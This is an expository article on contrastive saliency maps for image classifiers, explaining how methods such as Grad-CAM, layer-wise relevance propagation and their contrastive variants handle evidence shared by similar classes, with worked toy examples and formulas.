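# Stability and faithfulness of contrastive saliency maps when classes share features

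## What is a contrastive saliency map, and what does stability mean for one?

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one chosen output of a model. For images, the parts are usually pixels or small patches, and the scores appear as a heat map over the picture. A contrastive saliency map instead scores each part by how much it led the model to favour one class over another.

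The two kinds of map come apart most when the two classes resemble each other. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, give the example of a tiger shark and a great white shark. Much of what raises the score of one species also raises the score of the other, so a contrastive map has to leave out the common marine features and keep the few traits that tell the two apart. That small remainder may be just what the user wanted to see. It may also consist largely of error, since modest errors in two large numbers can swamp a small difference between them. Researchers have studied the matter mostly on convolutional networks, a long-established type of image classifier, and now and then on text classifiers. (Contrastive learning, a way of training models, is a separate subject. "Contrastive" here describes a question that someone puts to a finished model.)

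### Logits, gradients and maps

A classifier takes an input and computes one raw score per class, the class's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, leaves every probability unchanged. The ratio between two classes' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so that difference determines which of the two is more probable.

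The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a logit with respect to the input, which measures how fast the logit would rise as each pixel's value increased. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a slope near zero where the function is flat. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the pixel's value to estimate how much that pixel contributes to the logit. For a linear model, these estimates add up exactly to the logit, apart from any bias term.

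Many of the maps in this literature come from Grad-CAM or one of its relatives. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids with high values where some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last such stack. It takes the gradient of the logit for class $c$ with respect to every cell, averages it over the cells of each feature map $A^k$, and uses the average as that feature map's weight $\alpha_k^c$. The heat map is the weighted sum with all negative values set to zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$. This map is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, so software stretches it to the size of the picture. The method drops negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes. This is harmless for a map of one class but less so for a comparison of two.

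Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a classifier's score over the pixels instead of measuring slopes. In the version Bach, Binder and colleagues present in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), the procedure starts from the classifier's output and moves backwards through the layers. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to activation times weight, until it reaches the pixels. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance counts for the class and negative relevance against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints like these, not by a single formula. They note that different algorithms can satisfy the constraints and produce different maps, so the user has to choose a rule. The user also has to choose which class to explain, and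 *What is relevant in a text document?* runs LRP separately for each possible class of a text.

### Why P, and why P rather than Q

All of these maps answer the question "Why P?", where P is the target class, the one being explained. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) add a second question, "Why P, rather than Q?" Their example is a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird that looks somewhat like a flamingo. For "Why spoonbill?", Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body, with its shape and colour. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", their contrastive version of Grad-CAM highlights the neck, because a flamingo's neck is longer and S-shaped. Q, here the flamingo, is called the foil. Some methods use several foils at once, called a contrast set.

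The philosophical source is Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). Lipton argues that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause that made the difference, and that a cause common to both sides is not enough. In *Making a Difference*, he borrows an example from David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis went to Monash partly because he wanted to go where he had good friends, but this does not explain why he chose it over Oxford, since he had good friends there too. The invitation from Monash does explain the choice, if Oxford did not send one.

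Shared evidence, meaning input parts or internal features that raise the scores of both target and foil, corresponds to the friends. The comparison is easier with a classifier than in everyday life, because the model scores both classes on the same picture and we can subtract the foil's score from the target's.

### A toy classifier

A model with three features, each with the value 1, illustrates the arithmetic. Feature A is shared by the target and the foil, B is evidence only for the target, and C is evidence only for the foil. The target and foil logits are weighted sums of the features. A third class has a constant logit of 3.

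| | A (shared) | B (target only) | C (foil only) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target weights | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Foil weights | 4.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Target minus foil | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Softmax turns the logits 5.3, 5.2 and 3 into probabilities of about 50, 45 and 5 per cent. In a linear model, each input contributes its weight times its value. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* introduces LRP from this rule. Every value here is 1, so each contribution equals the weight. The gradient, gradient × input and the basic proportional rule of LRP therefore all give the same numbers, and differences between those methods cannot explain anything that happens to this model's maps.

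The single-class map for the target is then (5.0, 0.3, 0), with feature A by far the largest. In the contrastive map, (0.1, 0.3, −0.3), A is close to zero, B has the largest positive value, and C is negative because it favours the foil. A method that sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, would hide C. Both maps are correct, because A raises the target far above the third class but barely separates it from the foil.

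The entry of 0.1 is the difference between 5.0 and 4.9, each about fifty times its size. Most worries about contrastive maps start from subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers like these.

### Stable under what?

A map is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. The definition is incomplete until one specifies what changes. Four kinds of change appear in the literature, and a changed map is more clearly a fault for some of them than for others.

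The most obvious faults come from the method's own settings. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, varying one setting at a time while keeping the model and image fixed. With LIME, a method that masks random patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to the results, changing only the random seed produced a different map. The classifier had not changed, so the difference can only be noise from the method. Accuracy scores averaged over the whole dataset did not reveal the problem, which is a reason to look at individual maps. The choice of network layer is also a setting. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gets much worse at separating classes from deep to shallow layers of a residual network. Different layers hold different features, so two layers may give different maps without either map being wrong.

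The classic test of stability is to change the input slightly. If a little noise leaves the prediction alone but rearranges the map, few users would trust the map. The toy classifier passes this test because it is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere. Raising A from 1 to 1.1 increases its entry from 5.0 to 5.5 in the single-class map and from 0.1 to 0.11 in the contrastive one, a 10% increase in both. In deep networks, the slopes vary with the input, and how sharply they vary depends on training. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to images and compared how well gradient maps kept their pixel ranking. The rank correlation was about 36 times as high on average for classifiers trained to withstand adversarial noise as for ordinary ones. Some instability under input changes therefore comes from the model, and a saliency method that reflects it is working correctly.

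Stability under retraining is even less certain. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained the same architectures repeatedly on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of neurons that training switches off at random). They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models a map came from, and scored consistency from 0 (always separable) to 1 (indistinguishable). Neural networks averaged about 0.33, while kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, averaged 0.94. A slight but systematic difference in a few pixels is enough to separate two models, so a low score does not show that the maps would look different to a doctor. It also does not show that the maps are wrong, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different features. But the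 low score for neural networks is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the task rather than about one particular network.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a more recent paper, compares gradient attributions across four separately seeded versions of neural networks that plan vehicle routes. The versions agreed on the top-ranked stop in only about half of the comparisons, and agreed about as often on the best alternative that the explanation named. The paper attributes this to many stops carrying comparable weight and to tight margins of around 2 logits. Agreement on which broad family of features dominated a decision was much better, at 0.95 to 0.99 for one of the architectures. The paper studies routes rather than images, and its attributions are not contrastive maps, but the result may still be relevant to the toy classifier because its margin is only 0.1.

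Coarse summaries were also mostly stable in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which presents a method for finding the spurious cues an image model relies on. The paper acknowledges that maps can vary with the seed, but most of the correlations it computes from them stayed highly stable when the models were retrained with other seeds.

Only contrastive maps can be affected by a change of foil, because single-class maps have no foil. The map often should change, since a new foil changes the question. With the third class as the foil, the toy classifier's contrastive map becomes (5.0, 0.3, 0), identical to the single-class map. This is correct because the third class draws nothing from the features, so everything A draws from them counts. Prabhushankar and colleagues describe the same pattern in a photograph of a bull-mastiff. ImageNet has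 1,000 classes, so there are 999 possible foils. For most of them, including golf ball and minibus, the map highlights the dog's face. Against a boxer, a similar breed, it highlights a difference in the snout. Their evidence is the mean and variance of the 999 maps for that one image, so "most" describes only that image. When the map changes with the foil, this points to a fault only if the two foils are so alike that the answer should hardly differ.

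### Maps that never change, and maps that are wrong

Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that marked the centre of every picture would score perfectly on every test above. A map can also have nearly the opposite problem to instability and hardly change even when one asks about another class. Williamson and colleagues call this class-insensitivity. Selvaraju and colleagues show it for Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient, whose maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical on a picture with a cat and a dog. Williamson and colleagues test for it by comparing the most salient pixels for the model's first and second choices on the same image. They distinguish it from an older criticism, that some maps stay the same when one scrambles the model's weights.

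Class sensitivity is wanted change in a map, and stability is the absence of unwanted change. A method can fail at both. A map that barely changes between classes can still be correct. The toy classifier's single-class maps, (5.0, 0.3, 0) for the target and (4.9, 0, 0.3) for the foil, would look almost identical when drawn as heat maps, yet each gives the exact contributions to its own logit.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. A faithful map can be unstable, since a faithful map of a jagged function will also be jagged. However, Sarpong and Commey cite a result that smoothing a map over nearby inputs makes it less sensitive to input changes and, under certain conditions, no less faithful by one common measure. They see the real tension as between fidelity at a single point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood.

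For contrastive maps, the choice of which output to measure matters more. In the toy classifier, setting A to zero lowers the target's logit from 5.3 to 0.3 but only narrows the gap between target and foil from 0.1 to 0. Setting B to zero instead lowers the target's logit only from 5.3 to 5.0, but puts the foil ahead by 0.2. A tester who measures the target's logit will conclude that the single-class map found the important feature and the contrastive map missed it, while a tester who measures the gap will conclude the opposite.

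## Why do ordinary saliency maps look alike for similar classes?

The toy classifier's two single-class maps look alike because one shared feature dominates both. In a deep classifier, the classes share nearly the whole network. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, split a classifier into two parts. The first turns the picture into a list of feature values $h$, which every class uses. The second is a single linear layer that computes each logit as $z_c = w^c \cdot h$, ignoring the bias term. Only the weights $w^c$ are specific to class $c$.

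Gradient maps reflect this division. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x z_c = J(x)^T w^c$$

where $J(x)$ holds the slopes of the features with respect to the pixels and is the same for every class. If two classes have similar last-layer weights, their maps will usually be similar too.

The link is more direct for Grad-CAM. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that when Grad-CAM uses the layer just before the linear classifier, its weight for each feature map is the classifier's own weight, up to a constant. They compared the weights of different classes and found that most pairs had little in common, but some were very similar. One such pair is the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical, and both centre on the blue body.

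Maps for similar classes look even more alike when they are computed at an earlier layer. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found that features closer to the input are less specific to any class. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the image, so every position gets the same set of weights. If a layer's feature maps respond to cats and dogs alike, no single set of weights can separate the cat from the dog. This would explain why Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gets worse at earlier layers.

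### Masks and switches

Similar weights are only part of the explanation, because some methods produce the same map even for classes with little in common. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) reported this for LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Using AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, they made four LRP maps for each test photograph, one for each of the network's top three classes and one for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. They compared the maps by eye, without a similarity score, and described them as "almost identical", including those for the random classes. On photographs of zebras and elephants together, LRP marked both animals whichever of the two classes it was explaining.

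Their explanation rests on two standard components of these networks. A ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. The picture therefore determines which neurons are active (the ReLU mask) and which neuron has the largest value in each window (the pooling switches). LRP works backwards through these same neurons. An inactive neuron gets no relevance because its contribution is its activation, which is zero, times a weight. A max-pooling layer passes all its relevance to the neurons whose values it kept. Relevance can therefore reach only pixels that feed into the remaining neurons. The picture determines these pixels before anyone chooses a class to explain, so the choice of class affects only how much relevance each pixel gets.

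*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measured how similar Guided Backpropagation maps are across classes. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found this modified gradient insensitive to class. The experiment took photographs containing objects of several classes, converted each map to binary values, and compared the maps for every pair of classes present in a photograph. The share of pixels that agreed was close to 1 for all pairs. The original maps could still differ in magnitude, but software normally rescales each map for display, which can hide the difference.

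The mask-and-switch account explains why relevance reaches the same pixels, but not why those pixels receive it in nearly the same proportions. Gu and colleagues thought the account also covered the plain gradient, which passes through the same masks and switches. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) disagree in *When Explanations Lie*, and attribute the problem to the loss of negative values during the backward pass.

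Gu and colleagues used a version of LRP called the $z^+$-rule for all layers but the first. This rule divides each neuron's relevance among only the inputs that contribute positively, in proportion to their contributions. Going back through one layer therefore multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix with no negative entries, and going back through the network multiplies it by many such matrices in a row. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

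Relevance maps for two classes can become nearly identical within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they have (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which would look the same on a heat map. If each neuron instead passed 120% straight down and −20% across, the total would still be preserved, but the difference between the classes would grow by 40% per layer.

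Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The structural similarity score, which equals 1 for identical images, was very close to 1 for methods with the convergence problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Even in a network with only six layers, the $z^+$-rule turned random starting vectors into maps with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, does not converge in this way. Some LRP rules that give negative contributions a large enough weight also avoid convergence, although Sixt and colleagues found the resulting maps rather noisy.

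Few people had noticed this similarity, possibly because most ImageNet photographs show a single kind of object. A map that marks this object looks sensible for the correct class, and users who never request a map for another class will not discover that it looks the same.

### Similar classes or an insensitive method?

Comparing maps for two dissimilar classes can separate the effect of the method from the effect of class similarity. Rebuffi and colleagues did this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, correlating the map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely one, such as a Welsh corgi and a black widow spider for one picture. The correlation was close to 1 for Guided Backpropagation and for excitation backpropagation, which uses the $z^+$-rule, but negative for Grad-CAM. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) reports similar results on two datasets. Guided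 Backpropagation gave almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed", while Grad-CAM had a correlation of about zero or below.

Yet Williamson and colleagues report that Grad-CAM maps for a network's top two classes are often nearly identical. The findings are compatible, because a network's first and second choices tend to be classes with similar weights, while its last choice differs from the first about as much as any class can. Grad-CAM maps can therefore change with the class, but they change little when the classes are similar. Williamson and colleagues expect maps for a terrier and a poodle to differ less than maps for an airplane and a barbell. They still regard the overlap as a failure, partly because they also see it between classes with different meanings.

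### Credit for a shared unit

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the problem with a toy network. One hidden unit contributes strongly to both the second and the third output. Another contributes to the second output and distinguishes it from the third. When LRP is used to explain the second output, it assigns the most relevance to the shared unit, so the input driving that unit gets more relevance than the input driving the distinguishing unit.

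Suppose the shared unit adds 4 to the second and third logits, the distinguishing unit adds 1 to the second only, and the first logit is 0. The logits are then 0, 5 and 4. LRP attributes 4 of the second logit's 5 to the shared unit and 1 to the distinguishing unit, which accurately reflects where the 5 came from.

The softmax probability of the second class is about 73%. Removing the shared unit would lower it to 58%, and removing the distinguishing unit would lower it to 50%. The distinguishing unit therefore has the larger effect on the probability, although it has a quarter of the shared unit's relevance. Removing it would also make the second and third classes equally probable, whereas removing the shared unit would not change the ratio of their probabilities.

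Iwana and colleagues call this a misattribution, which is fair if the map is supposed to explain the choice of class. But the shared unit still helps both classes score higher than the remaining one, as feature A does in the toy classifier.

### Scores that the predictions do not determine

Single-class maps also have a more basic weakness, whether or not the classes are similar. Wang and Wang show that one can change a feature's score at will without changing any prediction. In the toy classifier from the previous section, adding 2 to feature A's weight for every class raises the logits from 5.3, 5.2 and 3 to 7.3, 7.2 and 5. The differences between the logits stay the same, so the probabilities do too, but A's score in the target's single-class map rises from 5.0 to 7.0. Subtracting 5 from those weights instead would give A a score of zero and make B look like the only feature that matters.

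A's contrastive score stays at 0.1 throughout because the same amount cancels on both sides of the subtraction. In this respect, the contrastive map is more stable. However, this stability requires subtracting the foil's full logit. Zhang and colleagues subtract only 0.6 times that logit by default, and A's score would then rise from 2.06 to 2.86.

The argument also holds for deep networks. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same arbitrary function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit. This changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

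Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding the same term to every logit. The term was 10 times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. The network's predictions stayed the same, but its Grad-CAM maps now highlighted the top left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze". Maps computed from the softmax probabilities did not change. A contrastive map based on the difference between two logits would not have changed either, because the added term cancels.

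Lerma and Lucas demonstrated a possible attack, and it is less clear how often something similar happens by accident. They think it could, because training cannot remove a term that has no effect on the loss. But adding such a term does not lower the loss either. With the usual loss, the gradients for all the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last-layer weights over all classes at its random starting value. With 1,000 classes this average is normally close to zero, so a large shift shared by every class is unlikely to arise in the last layer by itself. A few similar classes can still have large weights on the same features, as the grosbeak and the grandala do.

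Single-class maps often look sensible, which would also be strange if they were arbitrary in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit contains information about what pictures of a class typically look like, beyond what the classifier needs for its decision. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with an extra objective that made this implicit picture of each class match the data more closely. The gradient maps improved, even though the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. If they are right, a single-class map may show what makes the picture look like a grosbeak without showing what made the network choose "grosbeak".

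### When similar maps are correct

Zhang and colleagues note that the grosbeak's blue body raises both logits. Each of the two maps is therefore accurate for its own logit, like the toy classifier's single-class maps. A method that forced the two maps to look different would have to leave out something that each logit depends on.

Wang and Wang describe a network that mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving the albatross a probability of 22% and the fulmar 73%. The Grad-CAM maps for both species correctly highlighted the bird. Blurring the pixels with negative values in the albatross map should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 5%. Wang and Wang explain that most of the bird's features count for both species but count more for the fulmar. The map correctly highlighted evidence for an albatross, but it could not show that the same evidence favoured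 the fulmar even more.

Two maps can also look alike when the model uses different features in the same place for each class. A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. If a wing's colour is evidence for one species and its shape is evidence for another, both maps should mark the wing. Contrastive maps do not always remove this overlap. Gu and colleagues developed a contrastive version of LRP that separates zebras from elephants, but they acknowledge that its maps for similar classes still look similar.

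## How do contrastive methods remove the evidence that classes share?

Nearly all contrastive methods take an explanation of the target class and subtract something that represents the other classes. They differ in what they subtract and at which step, and these differences can change the explanation substantially. In the toy classifier, the shared feature A almost vanishes under some methods and ranks first under others.

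### Explaining the logit difference

The simplest approach keeps the saliency method but explains the logit difference $z_t - z_f$ instead of the target's logit $z_t$, where $f$ is the foil. Softmax depends only on such differences, so replacing a two-class model's two outputs with a single output equal to their difference would not change how it classifies. Wang and Wang argue that explanations should agree between the two designs. The map of the single output matches the map of the difference, not the map of either logit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same idea to concepts, which are patterns extracted from the network's activations, instead of pixels. The sign of a concept's score shows which of the two classes it favours.

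For many methods, explaining the difference between two class scores gives the same result as making a map for each class and subtracting them. This is true of gradients because subtracting two scores also subtracts their gradients, and it remains true when the gradients are multiplied by the input. It is also true of integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline (often a black image) to the input image, as long as both maps use the same baseline. For Grad-CAM, the two results are equal before the final ReLU is applied.

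Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, relies on this. It gives feature map $k$ the weight

$$\alpha_k^{t,f} = \alpha_k^t - \gamma\,\alpha_k^f$$

and then proceeds like Grad-CAM. With $\gamma = 0$ the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and with $\gamma = 1$ it explains the full logit difference. The default is 0.6, averaged over the three classes most similar to the target. A feature that counts equally for the target and all three foils thus keeps 40% of its weight, so the removal is deliberately partial. The method needs no picture of the foil, because the classifier already has weights for it. With CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, the foil can even be a phrase. Comparing "red epaulets" with "bird" marks the red patches on a bird's shoulders.

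When a method uses a ReLU, subtracting the foil's scores from the target's before the ReLU can give a different map from subtracting them after it. Suppose a cell of the heat map scores −1 for the target and −3 for the foil. It counts against both classes, but less against the target, so it contributes +2 to the logit difference. Grad-CAM's ReLU would set both scores to 0, so subtracting the finished maps would give 0. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which subtracting finished maps gives noisy results while Finer-CAM leaves the background clean. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at every layer of the backward pass, so its map of the logit difference generally does not equal the difference between its maps for the two classes.

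Normalising each map separately before subtracting causes a similar error. Suppose two cells contribute 4 and 2 to the target's logit, and 2 and 1 to the foil's. They then contribute 2 and 1 to the difference between the logits. If software first rescales each map to a maximum of 1, both maps become (1, 0.5), and subtracting them gives zero in both cells.

*Divisive Decisions* (2025), which uses saliency maps to train two-class models, subtracts first and then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. This keeps the relative spacing of the values but moves the zero point. The toy classifier's contrastive map, (0.1, 0.3, −0.3), would become (0.67, 1, 0). Feature A would look two-thirds as important as B, and the map would no longer show where evidence for the target ends and evidence for the foil begins.

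### Contrastive LRP

With LRP, the two routes can give different answers even without a final ReLU. A new output neuron for the toy classifier's logit difference has weights 0.1, 0.3 and −0.3. The $z^+$-rule ignores the negative weight and divides the score of 0.1 between A and B, giving (0.025, 0.075, 0). Subtracting the two classes' LRP maps instead gives (0.1, 0.3, −0.3).

Gu and colleagues subtract maps. To explain "zebra", their contrastive LRP follows these steps:

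1. Run LRP from the zebra logit to get a map $R$.
2. Construct a "non-zebra" concept from all the other classes. Divide the zebra's score equally among them and run LRP from there to get a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$.
3. Subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The reasoning is that pixels on prominent edges get high relevance for every class, while pixels that matter for zebras get more relevance in the zebra map than in the maps for other classes.

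LRP passes relevance back linearly, so a single pass is enough. As Iwana and colleagues restate the method, the target starts with relevance $z_t$ and each of the other $C-1$ classes starts with $-z_t/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. These values add to zero, whatever the other classes' logits are. If the foil were the only other class in the toy classifier, it would start with −5.3, although its logit is 5.2, and the map before the final cut would be (0.006, 0.3, −0.306). Contrastive LRP would therefore remove nearly all of A, including most of the 0.1 by which A favours the target.

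Gu and colleagues also construct the "non-zebra" concept in another way, by reversing the signs of the zebra's own last-layer weights. Under the $z^+$-rule, the second map then shows the evidence against "zebra". This version uses no other class's weights, so it cannot distinguish evidence that zebras share with horses from evidence specific to zebras.

### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Wang and Wang compare three ways of subtracting many classes at once. Let $\phi_t$ be the target's single-class map and $\phi_s$ the map of another class $s$.

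$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Mean contrast:}\quad & \phi_t - \tfrac{1}{C-1}\textstyle\sum_{s\neq t}\phi_s\\
\text{Max contrast:}\quad & \phi_t - \phi_{s^*},\quad s^* = \text{the other class with the highest logit}\\
\text{Weighted contrast:}\quad & \phi_t - \textstyle\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\phi_s,\quad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k}}
\end{aligned}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities that softmax would give the other classes if the target class were left out. The paper cites contrastive LRP as an example of mean contrast. This is only roughly right, because contrastive LRP gives each other class a share of the target's score instead of that class's own score.

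In the toy classifier, $\alpha_s$ is 0.90 for the foil and 0.10 for the third class. The three contrasts give these maps:

| | A (shared) | B (target only) | C (foil only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contrast | 2.55 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Max contrast | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.27 |

Weighted contrast ranks A first even though the foil has nine-tenths of the weight, because the third class still counts for a tenth.

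In all three formulas, the weights on the other classes add up to one. When the maps are gradients, a term added to every logit, such as Srinivas and Fleuret's arbitrary function, therefore cancels.

Weighted contrast is closely related to the softmax probability. The probability $p_t$ depends on the logits through

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_s} = -p_t\,p_s \quad (s \neq t).$$

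By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t} p_t\,p_s\nabla z_s = p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\nabla z_s\Big].$$

The fraction $p_s/(1-p_t)$ equals $\alpha_s$, so the bracket is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. The factor in front is the same positive number across the whole picture, about 0.25 in the toy classifier, so it changes the size of the map but not its pattern. *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes?”* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) therefore describes the method as ordinary backpropagation that starts after the softmax layer instead of before it. The method needs only one backward pass, rather than a separate map for every class.

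*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves an equivalent formula for Grad-CAM maps $E$ before the ReLU:

$$E_t^{\text{post}} = p_t\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\,(E_t^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}})$$

A "post" map explains the probability, and a "pre" map explains the logit. In this form, the map for the probability is a sum of pairwise contrastive maps, each weighted by the other class's probability. For feature A in the toy classifier, the foil contributes 0.45 × 0.1 and the third class contributes 0.05 × 5.0. The third class therefore accounts for about 85% of A's score, even though its probability is only 5%.

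*DiffGradCAM* (2025), by Piland, Sweet and Czajka, tests a similar set of contrasts. It subtracts the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or a smooth maximum, which is $\log\sum_{s\neq t}e^{z_s}$ up to a constant. The gradient of the smooth maximum is $\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla z_s$, so this version is the same as weighted contrast, and it explains the target's log-odds, $\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$. The mean version was almost indistinguishable from Grad-CAM on ImageNet. This is expected if the gradients of all 1,000 logits add up to nearly zero, because mean contrast then multiplies the single-class map by about 1,000/999.

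Using the log-odds also avoids a numerical problem. When the target's probability is 0.9999, the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is only about 0.0001, and rounding errors can start to matter. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. It also proposes the log probability as an alternative, which changes the factor to $1-p_t$. This helps when the target is improbable but not when the classifier is nearly certain. The log-odds make the factor exactly 1 and leave the weights $\alpha_s$ unchanged.

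### Where the equivalence holds

The equivalence is exact for the gradient, gradient × input, Grad-CAM, and activation × gradient at an inner layer. A final ReLU does not break the equivalence if it is applied after the classes are combined, because multiplying by a positive number does not change which values are negative.

Wang and Wang extend the claim to LRP, arguing that LRP equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. This is true of the basic proportional rule in a network without bias terms, but not of the $z^+$-rule, which discards negative contributions.

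Integrated gradients needs more care. Wang and Wang's argument concerns ReLU networks without bias terms, where doubling the input doubles every logit. The slopes of the logits are then constant along the path from a black image to the picture, and integrated gradients reduces to gradient × input. Softmax does not have this property, because doubling the logits does not double the probabilities. With a black baseline, integrated gradients for the probability is

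$$\text{IG}_i(p_t) = x_i\int_0^1 p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_i}\Big]d\tau,$$

with everything inside the integral evaluated at the dimmed picture $\tau x$. Both $p_t$ and the weights $\alpha_s$ change along the way. In a network without biases, all logits are zero for the black image, so the path starts at mean contrast and ends at the weighted contrast of the actual picture. With two classes the only weight is always 1, and the map keeps its pattern. With three or more, it generally does not.

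The toy classifier shows how large the discrepancy can be, although its third class has a constant score and therefore a bias. As the three features rise together from 0 to 1, the target's probability rises from 5% to 50%, and the foil's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.90. Integrated gradients for the probability gives about (0.43, 0.05, −0.03), so feature A's score is eight times B's. With gradient × input on the same probability, it is only twice B's. Both results are correct, because integrated gradients reflects that A did most to raise the target's probability from 5%, while gradient × input reflects A's much smaller advantage over B at the final picture.

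One can get true weighted contrast from integrated gradients by fixing the weights at their values for the actual picture and explaining $z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s z_s$. Users should also check which output their software explains. Wang and Wang note that PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax layer, so popular tools such as Captum often apply integrated gradients to the logit.

### Softmax-gradient LRP

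Iwana and colleagues object to contrastive LRP's equal penalties, because a class that is nowhere in the picture costs as much as one that is plainly visible. Their softmax-gradient LRP uses the derivatives of the probability as starting relevance:

$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_s = -p_t\,p_s \quad (s\neq t)$$

These values also add up to zero. LRP carries them back to the pixels, and a final step sets negative values to zero. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, "elephant" now gets a much larger penalty than "teapot".

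The three-output network from the previous section has logits of 0, 5 and 4. The shared unit adds 4 to the second output and the distinguishing unit adds 1. To explain that output, contrastive LRP starts with 5 there and −2.5 at each of the others. This leaves the shared unit with 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the distinguishing unit with 1, so the shared unit still ranks first. Softmax-gradient LRP starts with 0.198 at the second output and −0.195 at the third. The distinguishing unit gets 0.040, while the shared unit gets 0.159 − 0.195 = −0.036, which the final step sets to zero.

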